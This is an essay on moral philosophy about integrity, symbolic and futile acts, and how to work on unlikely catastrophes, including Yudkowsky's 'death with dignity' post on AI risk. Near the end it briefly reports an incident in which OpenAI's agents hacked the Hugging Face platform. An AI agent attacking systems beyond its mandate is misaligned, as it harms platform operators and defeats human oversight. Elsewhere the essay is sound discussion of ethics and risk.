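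This analysis fits his earlier *integrity objection* to utilitarianism, which he explained with a second example. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. His family badly needs the money, and if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the post and push the research further. Williams thought that George should refuse. He argued that it is absurd to expect a man to set aside a conviction he has built his life around whenever other people's plans make that the most useful thing to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) points out that "integrity" here means wholeness, the connection between a person and his actions, rather than the virtue of sticking to one's principles.

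Glover replied that people can discount some of their moral feelings without falling apart. An atheist with a religious upbringing may feel guilty for staying in bed on Sunday, and he is right to ignore the feeling. Williams answered that this is a poor comparison because the former churchgoer wants to be free of such feelings altogether, whereas Jim will want to go on hating killing after he leaves the square. The utilitarian wants him to as well.

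Williams added that a world full of generous, affectionate and determined people cannot also be one in which everyone does exactly what utilitarianism requires. Glover could accept this, since he admires traits that sometimes lead to bad decisions. They disagree about what it means to call such a decision wrong. Glover means that the person should have acted differently. Williams doubts that calling the decision wrong means much when the person deliberated just as someone with his good character would.

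Nikhil Venkatesh has recently replied on the utilitarian side. In *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem* (Venkatesh 2024), he interprets the objection as a claim about what utilitarians can feel. They must regard each of their projects as something they might have to drop, so they can't be committed to any of them in Williams's sense. In *Against commitment* (Venkatesh 2022), he accepts this and concludes that people should do without such commitments. Nobody pursues a project alone. Birdwatchers need other people to make their binoculars, and doctors need patients, as well as other people to make drugs and grow food. Venkatesh argues that, because of this dependence, several moral principles besides utilitarianism require people to treat their projects as dispensable. They can still support causes and love their families, as long as they are willing to consider alternatives.

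This reply is more convincing when applied to a campaigner than to George. George would have to help build the weapons he opposes, but a campaigner who moved from pandemics to vaccination would not betray anything she believed in. She also lives on her donors' money, so they can reasonably expect her to consider whether she would do more good elsewhere.

### Whether Daniel is self-indulgent

Daniel is in a weaker position than Jim in one respect. Jim's objection to killing is about the person he would kill. The vaccination post is good work, so Daniel can't explain his choice as a refusal to take part in something horrible.

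Like "not through me", "I did all I could" can express many different motives. Daniel might be thinking about the people a pandemic would kill, and use the sentence to stop himself from slacking. Or he might be trying to live up to the example of a conscientious colleague. On Williams's account, neither would be self-indulgent. But in the original example, Daniel mainly wants to be able to say the sentence. He has let thoughts of his own record replace thoughts of what other people need, and this kept him from moving to the more useful job.

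Daniel still may not fit the description completely. For Williams, self-indulgence includes some self-esteem and some pleasure in one's own virtue. If Daniel gets no pleasure from his record and only dreads having a bad one, "self-indulgent" is an odd word for him, though his concern is still misdirected.

The nature of Daniel's work does not count against him. The people he hopes to protect are unidentified, but so are the people protected from radiation in Williams's example. The catastrophe is unlikely, but a lifeguard on a quiet beach isn't vain just because she will probably not have to rescue anyone. Distance does make the fault harder to notice, though, because the victims of a future pandemic can't tell Daniel that his latest report is useless, the way a sick friend can tell a visitor to go home.

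Suppose that Daniel took a large pay cut to do this work. By Williams's reasoning, that counts in his favour, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for most people. Daniel wants to have done his utmost, and a sacrifice helps make an effort look like someone's utmost, so giving up the salary also gets him something he wants. Other people may also lose from his decision to stay. If his place in the campaign were worth only 30 expected lives and the vaccination job 40, his staying would mean ten more deaths among them in expectation.

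Ruth could have the same fault even though she decides by calculation. Suppose she resigned in the middle of an outbreak, leaving colleagues who relied on her, because she liked to think of herself as someone who always follows the evidence. Even if her calculation was correct, she would resemble the utilitarian who abandons a person who depends on him.

Williams deliberately leaves aside a further question about officials. Citizens expect a minister to get results, and they may know that this will involve some unpleasant acts. Williams thinks it is unclear how much a minister's personal moral judgement should count in such a role. A campaigner who answers only to her own conscience does not face this problem.

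### Two tests of motive

If the fault is misdirected concern, it should become visible when achieving the best result and keeping the best record require different actions. Williams's account suggests two tests, though he doesn't propose any himself.

One test is whether the person would be glad if somebody else solved the problem. Suppose a rival institute develops a vaccine against every strain of influenza, making ten years of Daniel's work unnecessary. Some disappointment would prove little, because he might miss his colleagues and the sense of purpose. It would be more revealing to know whether he would have sent the rivals his unpublished data if they had asked for it. Someone like Jacinta, who jumped into the pond ahead of a better rescuer, might have kept it back.

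Daniel would probably have sent it, because he wants to have tried, and that will be true whoever succeeds. So although the test catches people who want to be the rescuer, it can easily miss people like him, who want a record of effort.

The other test is whether the person would switch to duller but more useful work. Suppose Daniel writes speeches about the next pandemic, but his organisation has a greater need for someone to track which factories can make masks. Someone thinking about the victims would take that job, perhaps reluctantly. Daniel might take it too, because years of tedious work would look good on his record. He would find it harder to accept useful work that didn't look like an effort against pandemics, such as giving up his post to a better candidate and taking the vaccination job he has already turned down.

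Failing the second test does not prove that someone is self-indulgent. George turns down the more useful job, and Williams thinks he is right to. Daniel might doubt the figures, have promised his colleagues that he would stay, or know that he would do dull work badly. His refusal counts against him only if he accepts that the other job would do more good, has no other strong reason to stay, and stays for the sake of his record.

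Passing the tests proves even less, because both depend on what people imagine they would do, and someone with a flattering picture of himself will imagine himself doing the right thing. Williams warns that it is not at all easy to tell how far each kind of motive is at work in someone else or in oneself, which he considers very different matters. People's past actions are better evidence. Daniel's colleagues could ask whether he has ever recommended a rival for a grant, or spent a month on work nobody would thank him for. But a vain man who knew about the tests could do these things to be the sort of person who passes them.

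Testing one's motives too much can also encourage the fault. A campaigner who examines her motives every evening spends that time thinking about herself. She may not need perfectly pure motives, since Williams allows that people may need a kind of self-esteem to acquire good motives and keep them. She would do better to ask what needs to be done, a question Yudkowsky borrowed from Brust's novel, because the answer depends on the state of the vaccine stockpile rather than on her character.

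## Acts valued for what they stand for

Asking what needs to be done is less helpful when nothing a person can do is likely to work. Suppose Daniel learns that a government laboratory is making a flu virus more infectious. He is sure that no campaign will stop it, and he may lose his job if he speaks out. If he objects anyway because the danger to other people horrifies him, he isn't self-indulgent in Williams's sense. But he doesn't expect results, so it is hard to say what reason he has to object.

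In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (1979, reprinted 1991), the philosopher Thomas Hill considers people who protest with no reasonable hope of achieving the usual aims: ending an injustice, preventing another, or at least touching some consciences. Their protest is also risky for them and may do others as much harm as good. Hill writes that some people admire these protesters and feel that "one cannot stand silently by". Others think the gesture is foolish and suspect that the protester only wants to be, or to look, morally pure.

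Hill finds the second reaction easy to understand because it judges acts by their probable consequences, but the first needs more explanation. His answer, quoted in Flanigan's *Futile Resistance as Protest* (2023), is that what makes such protest commendable is "not intended results but the underlying values expressed". This does not explain why anyone should make a sacrifice to express a value she could hold just as sincerely in silence.

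### Being for the good

Robert Adams (1997), in *Symbolic Value*, tries to answer this question by considering martyrs. The early Christian Church told its members never to offer a pagan sacrifice, whatever the threat and even if refusing would do no good. Christians could have performed the sacrifice and privately kept their faith. Yet many people who don't share that faith admire those who refused.

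Adams's main example is political and concerns Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German theologian who had opposed the Nazis from the start. According to The Raven's *The Great Masquerade of Evil*, he gave a critical radio address two days after Hitler came to power. On 17 June 1940 he was sitting outside a seaside café with his friend Eberhard Bethge when a loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. The other customers jumped up, some onto chairs, and sang with their arms outstretched. Bonhoeffer gave the Hitler salute as well. Bethge stood dazed, and Bonhoeffer whispered, "Raise your arm! Are you crazy?" He later explained that they would now have to run risks for very different things, but not for that salute. He was moving from public protest towards the conspiracy to kill Hitler, and the Nazis eventually executed him for his part in it.

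Adams admires Bonhoeffer and doesn't claim that he should have acted differently. But he would like the story of Bonhoeffer's life better without the salute, and he thinks a silent refusal would have been admirable even though it would probably have achieved nothing. The conspiracy required many lies, and most of them are easier to accept than the salute, so dishonesty can't be what made the salute worse. Adams argues that it was worse because it expressed loyalty to something evil. A large part of virtue is being *for* the good and *against* the bad, and symbolic acts are a way to be for or against something.

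Bonhoeffer was against Nazism in private, which Adams thinks is possible but not easy. A dog can dislike harsh treatment, but it can't be opposed to harshness in general because, unlike people, it has no language or other symbols with which to take a position. Someone who hides every sign of his opposition for long enough may start to wonder whether he is really opposed to the regime or only wishes he were.

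An obvious objection to this reason is that it concerns what the agent's own life expresses, while other people mostly care about what the agent does for them. Adams partly agrees, and says it would be selfish always to rank the symbolic value of one's life above consequences. But he thinks the critics misunderstand what people want from each other. We want other people as partners and friends, and don't see them only as tools or obstacles. So we care what they are for and against, and we value a morally good person as an ally as well as for being useful.

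This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that symbolic acts concern only the person who performs them, but it doesn't show that such acts are worth much on their own, because people mostly want allies who will help them. A man who sent flowers to a friend in hospital but refused to give the blood she needed would not convince her that he was on her side. Adams himself warns that symbolic expression must not replace whatever practical good a person can do.

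Adams therefore adds a second limit, that a symbolic act loses its point if it does too much harm to what it is meant to support. It would have been irresponsible of Bonhoeffer to refuse the salute if he could have ensured the overthrow of the Nazis by pretending to be one, but refusing might have been the best way left of being against Nazism if resistance had no realistic hope. Adams thinks Bonhoeffer's real situation was somewhere in between, and closer to hopeless than Bonhoeffer could believe.

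Adams also thinks most modern ethical theories offer no guidance to people who are helpless. Weighing consequences is useful only if a person can estimate fairly reliably what her options would lead to, and at least one option has a significant chance of making things substantially better. Often neither is true. People still have to live through illness, dictatorship and the deaths of their friends, and they can do it well or badly. Sending a card to a sick friend is a way of being for her when we can't cure her. It may cheer her up, but only because she is glad to know her friends are for her.

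None of this helps Daniel justify turning down the vaccination job. Vaccinating children is also a way of being for human life, and it saves lives. If the job would save more lives in expectation, staying in the campaign would express his concern for other people while saving fewer of them. By Adams's second limit, that loss would undermine the expression. Symbolic value is more plausible as a reason when the alternatives are about equally good, or when there is nothing useful to do.

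### Symbolic utility

In his 1991 Tanner Lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposes including symbolic value in the calculations of decision theory. He suggests that an act can get value from what it symbolises as well as from the outcomes it might cause, and he calls this extra value *symbolic utility*. He takes the idea from Freud. A compulsive hand-washer, for example, may value washing as he would value being free of guilt, because washing stands for that in his mind.

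Some cases are less irrational. Nozick thinks that when we treat people with respect, we put ourselves "on the side of" what is valuable, and perhaps ally ourselves with everything else on that side. Adams holds a similar view, though he isn't sure that he and Nozick mean the same thing. Adams's account doesn't include Freudian symbols, and in some of the acts that interest him most, people abandon calculation.

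Symbolic utility matters for work on unlikely catastrophes because it doesn't follow the expected value formula. A one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal need not have a tenth of the goal's symbolic utility, and might not symbolise the goal at all. In other cases, an act that is very unlikely to succeed might keep its full meaning.

That could explain why some people feel no less committed to a cause when its chances fall. If joining the campaign stands for saving humanity in Daniel's mind, it may do so equally well whether the odds are 1 in 100 million or 1 in 10³⁰. But symbolic value would then be a poor guide to which projects deserve his time, because building a shelter that can't keep out fallout might stand for saving humanity too. Nozick doesn't say when a chance becomes too small to symbolise the goal, and he acknowledges that no one has yet developed a detailed theory of symbolic utility.

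Symbolic utility can also count against preventing catastrophes. Nozick mentions the argument that people care more about rescuing a trapped miner than about preventing future accidents partly because of what a rescue symbolises. The people the campaign might save are more like the miners in future accidents. He also observes that reducing an evil from one instance to none means more to people than reducing it from two to one. Someone with this attitude to risks might pay to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk rather than cut another from 2 in 1,000 to 1.9 in 1,000, although the second option removes ten times as much risk.

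Nozick knew that symbols can lead people to do harm. He suggests that some anti-drug measures symbolise reducing drug use, and that minimum wage laws symbolise helping the poor, whatever their actual effects. One sign that people value a policy as a symbol is that they keep supporting it despite strong evidence that it doesn't work, or refuse to look at the evidence. A reformer may then have to offer them a less harmful policy that stands for the same thing. By this test, colleagues should worry about a campaigner who doesn't want to know whether his reports have ever changed a government's plans.

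### Resistance that cannot succeed

Flanigan also defends futile acts, but without assigning them any value to be weighed. The argument starts from a puzzle about self-defence. Most philosophers think a person may harm an attacker only if doing so is necessary to stop the attack and likely to work. On this view, a victim with no chance of stopping a much stronger attacker would have no right even to scratch his face, which is very hard to believe.

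The best-known solution is that she is defending something else. Daniel Statman thinks it is her honour, and Helen Frowe thinks it is her moral standing. Flanigan objects that honour can be lost, so Statman's solution might deny the right to resist to someone who had already lost hers. It is also unclear why anyone would need force to defend their moral standing, since it can't be lost.

Another problem is that a minor insult can't justify much harm to the attacker, while a serious one should also count in ordinary self-defence, where it would justify more force than people usually think acceptable. If neither a beating nor the insult it carries is bad enough to justify killing the attacker, but the two added together are, then on Frowe's view the victim would be allowed to kill him over a beating.

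Flanigan concludes that people who resist without hope are protesting. Frederick Douglass, the American abolitionist, described fighting Covey, a man whose business was breaking the will of slaves. When Covey asked whether he meant to keep resisting, Douglass answered that he did, "come what might", because Covey had treated him like a brute for six months and he would stand it no longer. Douglass won the fight, but he had decided to resist whether he won or not. Flanigan thinks he was right to, because fighting back was a fitting response to the wrong done to him.

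A response is *fitting* when its object merits it, as a kindness merits gratitude. Flanigan treats fittingness as an idea that nothing deeper can explain. Protest fits a wrong only if it is directed at whoever is responsible, in proportion to the wrong, and adequate, meaning strong enough to answer it. A mild complaint is not an adequate response to slavery, just as a mumbled "thanks" is not enough for someone who has saved your life.

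In *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Flanigan applies this to the Warsaw ghetto in 1943. Once the residents understood that the Nazis meant to kill them all, they could do nothing and die, or fight and almost certainly die. Hardly anyone thinks they were wrong to fight. Flanigan says that people who judge radical protest by what it achieves often miss the point, and should first ask what the protesters said and whether they said it well.

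The ghetto is a persuasive example but an extreme one, because the fighters had nothing left to lose and harmed only the people who had come to kill them. In less extreme cases, the condition of adequacy is worrying because it pushes people towards stronger acts, including violent ones, without requiring that these do any good. Flanigan considers the objection that peaceful protest might be adequate too, which would make the violence gratuitous, and replies that non-violence usually expresses more love for the attacker than he deserves. That may be true of Gandhi's followers, but not of every peaceful refusal, since Bonhoeffer could have refused to give the Nazi salute without expressing love for Hitler.

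### "Not in Our Name"

In February 2003 about 1.5 million people marched through London against the coming invasion of Iraq, many carrying signs that read "Not in My Name". An American anti-war group used the plural, "Not in Our Name". British troops still took part in the invasion.

Some critics thought the slogan was self-absorbed. A few months before the invasion, The Christian Science Monitor's *What kind of antiwar movement is this?* criticized protesters for disowning the war when they should have been trying to stop it. The main character in Ian McEwan's novel *Saturday* is just as scornful of the marchers' "cloying self-regard".

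Jonathan Parry (2023), in *What's the Point of Protest?*, argues that the Iraq war was in one respect about the people who protested against it. The British government had justified the war partly as a way to protect people in Britain from terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. By marching, the protesters refused to let the government use their safety as its excuse.

Parry compares two opponents of a shopping centre that will force people out of their homes. Tammy's pension fund has invested in the developer, so she has good reason to want her money moved. Gina is young and unemployed and has no money in the project, but the government says it is evicting people to create jobs for young people like her. He thinks she can withdraw her support in a similar way, by saying publicly that she doesn't want this done for her sake. Both women would preserve their integrity, and Gina would make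 clear where she stands towards the families who lose their homes, even if she can't save any of the houses.

Tena Thau, a colleague of Parry's at the London School of Economics, replied the following month. Thau agrees that the march was worthwhile but gives other reasons. It had some chance of stopping the war, it could have contributed to a larger movement, and protests can show people that others are on their side. Thau also thinks Tammy should move her pension, because divestment campaigns can work, as the one against apartheid did. If we knew in advance that such a campaign would have no effect, Thau thinks, joining it might still feel good but would have no moral value.

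Thau also worries that people who feel they have avoided complicity will stop trying to end the harm. Fossil fuel companies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading the public to change its habits, which diverts attention from the companies' own. Thau thinks most protesters meant something simpler by the slogan than Parry suggests, namely that it was their government, so they had a special responsibility to stop the war. The movement faded after 2003, and the war killed over 300,000 people. Thau writes that if the protesters preserved their integrity, "that means nothing next to this".

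That comparison shows that integrity matters much less than 300,000 lives, but not that it is worth nothing when no lives depend on it. Gina's statement doesn't harm the evicted families, and they might well be glad she made it. But Thau is right about the protesters who went home satisfied, if they could have shortened the war by continuing. In that case, they would also have violated Adams's second limit.

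### Risks with and without a culprit

Flanigan requires protest to address whoever is responsible. Unlike Nazi officials, slave breakers and governments that start wars, an asteroid can't be told that it is doing wrong. If astronomers discovered one that was certain to destroy the Earth in a year and couldn't be deflected, firing a rocket at it would be a futile attempt at defence, but not a protest. Flanigan thinks that "shouting into the void" isn't fitting, although it may be cathartic. In another of Flanigan's examples, throwing a grenade to derail a runaway railcar is simply a way to stop it, because nobody can have a dispute with a railcar. Parry's argument doesn't apply to the asteroid either, since nobody is sending it for our benefit.

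Part of Adams's argument still holds. He includes disease among the things that make people helpless, and someone can be for a sick friend without having anyone to blame. In the last year before the asteroid hits, people could be for one another by looking after frightened children or keeping the hospitals open. An engineer might build the hopeless rocket in the same spirit. Adams says that even a conspirator who knows his struggle is hopeless can be against an evil regime by continuing to fight, and he doubts that any general rule determines how people should choose. But the engineer would have no special reason to choose the rocket over hospital work, which could at least relieve some pain.

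Real asteroids are different, because people can find them early and perhaps deflect them. The useful work is also the best expression of concern for the people in danger, so symbolic value adds little to Ruth's reasons for doing it. Protest can still be fitting when someone neglects that work. For example, astronomers could protest if a minister closed an asteroid-tracking telescope to save a trivial sum. Their protest should be proportionate to her negligence, which might be ordinary, rather than to the size of the asteroid.

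The laboratory that worries Daniel differs because people are creating the danger. Suppose two such laboratories each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. The director of the first has asked outside experts to review the work, published their estimates, and promised to stop if they advise it. The director of the second has hidden a report of an earlier leak. Ruth would treat both risks, and a natural virus with the same odds, alike if she could reduce them all equally easily. But the second director deserves a much angrier protest than the first, and a natural virus warrants no protest. The strength of a symbolic reason therefore depends on how badly someone has behaved as well as on how likely the catastrophe is.

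The second director has wronged people even if the virus never escapes, just as a drunk driver has wronged the pedestrians he happens to miss. Protest can therefore be appropriate even when the baseline risk is low. The level of risk still matters, because almost everything people do puts others at some tiny risk, and it would be absurd to protest against every sober driver. The physicists who declared the particle collider safe may have been too easily satisfied, but they had at least asked whether it might kill anyone. To protest against them as reckless, a critic would need to say how much risk people may impose on others without their consent, which a theory of fitting protest doesn't specify.

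Climate change is harder because so many people contribute to it. In *Justifying Futile Climate Resistance*, Lai and Flanigan (2026) ask what could justify climate activism if disaster were inevitable. They answer that it could still be a fitting protest against "serious disregard for the lives of others", and that even violent resistance can be justified on these grounds. Much depends on the target, since an executive who hid what he knew about emissions fits that description better than commuters stuck behind a roadblock, who may be no more responsible than the people blocking the road. Flanigan makes a similar argument about oppressive states in *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest*, and stresses that it shows only that people *may* use violence, not that they should.

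The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that disaster is inevitable. Warming is a matter of degree, so even if some disaster is now certain, people can still make it less severe. An activist whose violence turned voters against cutting emissions would damage the cause she meant to stand for, and she couldn't excuse this by saying that nothing would have helped.

So Daniel has a reason to object to the laboratory that he wouldn't have if the virus were natural. If the government says the research is for the public's protection, he also has Gina's reason to answer that he doesn't want that kind of protection. How much he must do is less clear. Flanigan thinks that victims may protest less than a wrong merits, because the complaint is mainly theirs to waive, but that people who protest on behalf of others can fail to do enough. A single letter might be too little if the director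 has been hiding leaks. But Daniel could object without giving up other work, for example by working in the vaccination programme during the week and standing outside the laboratory with a sign on Saturdays.

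## Acting when success looks almost impossible

Daniel's Saturday protest takes so little time and effort that he can keep it up even if he is sure the laboratory will ignore him. It is harder to decide what to do with a whole career when a catastrophe seems likely and every plan to stop it will probably fail. In the invented campaign, humanity had a 99.9% chance of surviving the decade whatever Ruth did. Suppose instead that the chance were 0.1%, and that 1,000 people working together could raise it to 0.2%.

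By expected value, this project is much better than the campaign. Raising the chance of saving 8 billion people by 1 in 1,000 saves 8 million lives in expectation, or 8,000 per worker, compared with 80 per worker in the campaign. But many people would find the work unbearable, because they would expect to fail and die along with everyone else.

### "Death with Dignity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about this kind of discouragement on 1 April 2022, in a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke and quotes its opening claim that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard".

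Yudkowsky thought the chance of survival was so low that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%". People who cared only about surviving might then stop working, so he advised them to aim for something they could achieve, helping humanity die with a little more dignity. In his sense of the word, humanity dies with more dignity if someone warns the managers of a dangerous AI project before they go ahead, or if researchers work on the hard problems instead of easy ones that let them publish. He was glad that MIRI had tried to solve alignment, although he thought it had failed, because otherwise people might have faced the end wondering whether a serious effort would have been enough.

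This sounds like Daniel's wish to have tried, but Yudkowsky measured dignity strictly, by how much a project raises humanity's log odds of survival. By that measure, the token efforts he had mocked in *Trying to Try* would earn almost no dignity, and someone who wanted as much dignity as possible would do the same work as someone who wanted humanity to live.

Readers disagreed about how much of the post was a joke. A colleague at MIRI explained, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that the only jokes were the title and the final answer, which pretended that the rest of the post was a joke. Yudkowsky's gloom was sincere, but MIRI had not given up and did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity. Not all of them shared his view. Five MIRI researchers had answered a survey about a year earlier, and their estimates of humanity's chance of failure ranged from 66% to 98%, though five people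 may not represent the whole staff.

Yudkowsky and MIRI have since put more emphasis on what governments could do. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that even if two leading AI companies held back, a third would destroy the world perhaps a year later. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, repeats MIRI's warning about superhuman AI but says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien marked the first anniversary of the book of that name by giving away copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

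So8res is Nate Soares, MIRI's president and the book's other author. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reports that Soares thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than ten years left, but doesn't think the outcome is inevitable and does everything he can to prevent it. Soares referred to a 1948 essay in which C. S. Lewis says that if the atomic bomb comes, it should find people doing things like playing tennis instead of cowering. "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties," Soares said. Ruth could agree with him because lobbying might work, and Daniel because lobbying would be a good thing to be doing when the catastrophe came.

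### What log odds measure

The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving. At 0.1% they are 1 to 999, and at 0.2% they are 1 to 499, about twice as good. Log odds are the logarithm of this ratio. If *p* is the probability of survival and the logarithm is to base 2, they equal

log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or *bit*. Raising survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore adds about one bit. So does raising it from 50%, where the odds are 1 to 1, to 66.7%, where they are 2 to 1. But the second improvement adds about 167 times as much probability. With 8 billion lives at stake, improvements of one bit can have very different values:

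| Survival before | Survival after | Added probability | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 2 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | 0.008 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| 50% | 66.7% | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | 1 in 2,000 | 4 million |

A graph of the probability of survival against the log odds is shaped like a stretched S, almost flat at both ends and steepest at 50%. Yudkowsky calls it the logistic success curve. People near the bottom can work for years without seeing the probability rise noticeably, but they can see their progress if they measure it in bits, each of which is a doubling of the odds.

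A gain in the chance of survival that looks negligible now may turn out to be valuable if other people build on it. Suppose ten projects each double the odds of survival, starting from a 0.1% chance. The first adds only about 0.1 percentage points, but the last adds almost 17 and brings the total to just over 50%. The first project was as necessary as the last, since the chance would be about 34% if either one were missing. If nobody builds on the first project, it adds only 0.1 points.

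Yudkowsky defended the measure this way when a commenter called it incoherent. He said that the probability of survival is what matters in the long run. People should pursue log odds only in the short run, he said, while that probability is very low and they expect more chances to improve it. He compared this to a gambler who stakes only part of his money on each bet because he expects to bet again.

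The commenter's example shows what goes wrong if people treat log odds as the final goal. Suppose that one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival. A second plan gives either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability, depending on an unknown fact. The second plan is better, because its overall chance is 0.55%. But its *average* log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.3%, so someone who maximised that average would choose the first plan. He might even avoid learning the unknown fact, because doing so would lower his expected log odds.

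People who use log odds to decide where to help can also choose wrongly. Suppose two islands, each with a million inhabitants, face separate plagues that will kill either everyone or no one, and a doctor has time to visit only one island. She could raise the first island's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%, or the second's from 50% to 66.7%. Either visit would raise the log odds of survival by about one bit, but the first would save 1,000 people in expectation and the second about 167,000.

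The answer changes if the same people have to survive both plagues. Their overall chance is then 0.05%. The doctor could double that chance by working on the deadlier plague, but working on the other would raise it only to about 0.067%. So a nearly hopeless problem can deserve priority when everything else depends on solving it. But she can see this by multiplying the probabilities, without using log odds.

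Yudkowsky has described matching his own effort to the odds of survival. He fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, because effort changes the odds most at that point, and he partly burned himself out. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard. Some researchers think humanity's odds are still near that point. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Anyone who accepts that estimate has a strong ordinary reason to work on the problem and does not need dignity as a substitute goal.

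### Convenient assumptions and desperate measures

Much of the 2022 post warns against trying to escape from bad news. Yudkowsky imagines a reader with a clever scheme for saving the world. The reader admits that the scheme probably can't work but argues that everyone will die if it doesn't, so he may as well act as if it will.

This argument would be sound if nothing else could help in the cases where the scheme fails. But suppose the scheme depends on an assumption with a 1% chance of being true, and would work half the time if it were, so its chance of success is 0.5%, while more ordinary work has a 0.8% chance whether or not the assumption is true. Someone who takes the assumption for granted will compare 50% with 0.8% and choose the scheme, although the ordinary work is more likely to save everyone.

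Yudkowsky adds that people rarely stop at one such assumption, and go on to assume away each new fact that would doom them. If a plan relies on five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is about 1 in 3,000. He also thinks such plans often do harm, since they take money and people away from better work. If humanity survives, he expects it will be because some part of the problem turned out easier than expected, and people who had kept facing the facts were ready to take advantage of it.

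Desperate people may also be tempted to abandon ordinary ethics. The imaginary reader suggests lying about how much hope there is, to keep the public calm and supporters donating. Yudkowsky replies that if good people lied, nobody could believe them when they needed to work together. He also sees no point in doing wrong for a plan that will fail anyway.

That second reply is weaker than it sounds. One commenter was willing to break moral rules to improve the odds of success by 1 in 100,000. If that means the probability of success rises by that amount, the improvement is worth 80,000 expected lives, as much as the whole invented campaign. Ruth thinks a chance this small can justify years of honest work, so she can't reject dishonest work just because it would probably fail.

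She has a better reason to reject it, which another commenter took from the post. Most people can't judge effects this small, and may not even know whether a plan would help or hurt. A campaign of lies definitely harms the people it deceives, while its supposed benefit is smaller than any realistic error in the estimate. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be deceived has a further objection, which doesn't depend on the odds.

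The commenter who wanted to break the rules also rejected dignity as a goal. He argued that dignity exists only in human minds, so it will not matter if none are left, and that results count, not effort. This criticism does not apply to Yudkowsky's measure, under which people earn dignity only by making survival more likely. It is a stronger objection to dignity as a consolation, because if the effort fails, no one will be alive to take pride in it, so any comfort has to come beforehand.

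### Playing to your outs

Other critics accepted the strategy but disliked the attitude. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish points out that "dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and finds the phrase demotivating. Ladish prefers "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will almost always lose if she only tries to limit the damage, so she should work out which cards could still win her the game (her *outs*) and plan for one of them to come up. She knows she will probably lose, but she keeps trying to win.

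Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a more encouraging name. Most of the work may be finding outs, such as new ideas in alignment or policies that would allow more time, because people can't play to an out they haven't found.

That is also the comparison's main weakness. In the discussion of *Don't die with dignity*, one commenter objected that people facing a real catastrophe, unlike card players who know what is in their decks, do not know all their outs and may ruin some they haven't noticed. Another noted that one out may simply be the next few turns going better than expected, in which case careful ordinary play is best. A hundred people each playing to a different out could also get in one another's way.

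The comparison can also mislead people about sacrifice. In a card game, any win is better than any loss, so a player should make whichever move gives her the best chance of winning. Outside the game, people must also consider whether the best move is worth the sacrifice. As another commenter observed, an action that raises humanity's chance of survival by two percentage points may be worth a great deal of pain, while one that raises it by 0.02 points may not be.

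One reader defended dignity as a guide for people who can't see any way to succeed. They may think every plan has a 0% chance and still be able to tell which is more sensible, just as a programmer who can't find a bug can still tidy up the code. This advice is useful if they have good judgment about what is sensible. The same reader warned that dignity mustn't turn into a wish to avoid making a fuss or looking strange.

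*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) is a recent example of planning around what could still work. Jurkovic thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028, and that avoiding catastrophe may therefore require a pause or sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Most people in nontechnical AI safety jobs are working on plans that would take longer to pay off. Jurkovic advises them to press the AI companies directly or lobby California. Lobbying the federal government would make sense if there were an incident about ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

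That incident would be an out in the card player's terms, though nobody should wish for it. Jurkovic also wants some researchers to keep working on alignment in case superintelligence arrives without a pause. This partly answers the complaint about unknown outs, because it keeps the whole movement from relying on one forecast.

The evidence about which attitude works better is only anecdotal. Ladish knew a leading alignment researcher who lost some motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail. Another reader needed a period of mourning in 2017 but would not want to feel that way during an ordinary working day. Ladish was not very confident that "play to your outs" would suit other people.

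### Hope and despair

Both slogans assume that somebody can still improve the odds. If nobody could, there would be no dignity to earn in Yudkowsky's sense and no outs to play to. Ruth's reason to act would disappear too. Philosophers who write about hope have asked whether a person could still have a duty to act in such a case, or when the chance of success is too small to detect.

Most philosophers who write about hope agree that to hope for something is at least to want it and to think it possible but not certain. Someone can therefore hope even when the odds are very long. Hope seems to require something more, though, because two patients can want a drug to work equally strongly and agree that it has a 1% chance, yet one hopes while the other despairs. The one who hopes may keep the possibility in mind and make plans for it. If so, the odds alone don't determine whether someone should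 despair, and a campaigner can hope without raising her estimate of the chance of success.

A line of argument that goes back to Kant holds that acting from duty involves hope. Someone who sends money to the poor because she thinks she ought to doesn't first check that poverty will end. But her act has an aim, and she naturally hopes to achieve it, which commits her to thinking that it is really possible. On this view, the duty does not depend on a good chance of success, but a person who became convinced that success was impossible could no longer pursue the aim in the same way. This view fits Yudkowsky's situation in 2022, since he never claimed that the chance of success was exactly zero.

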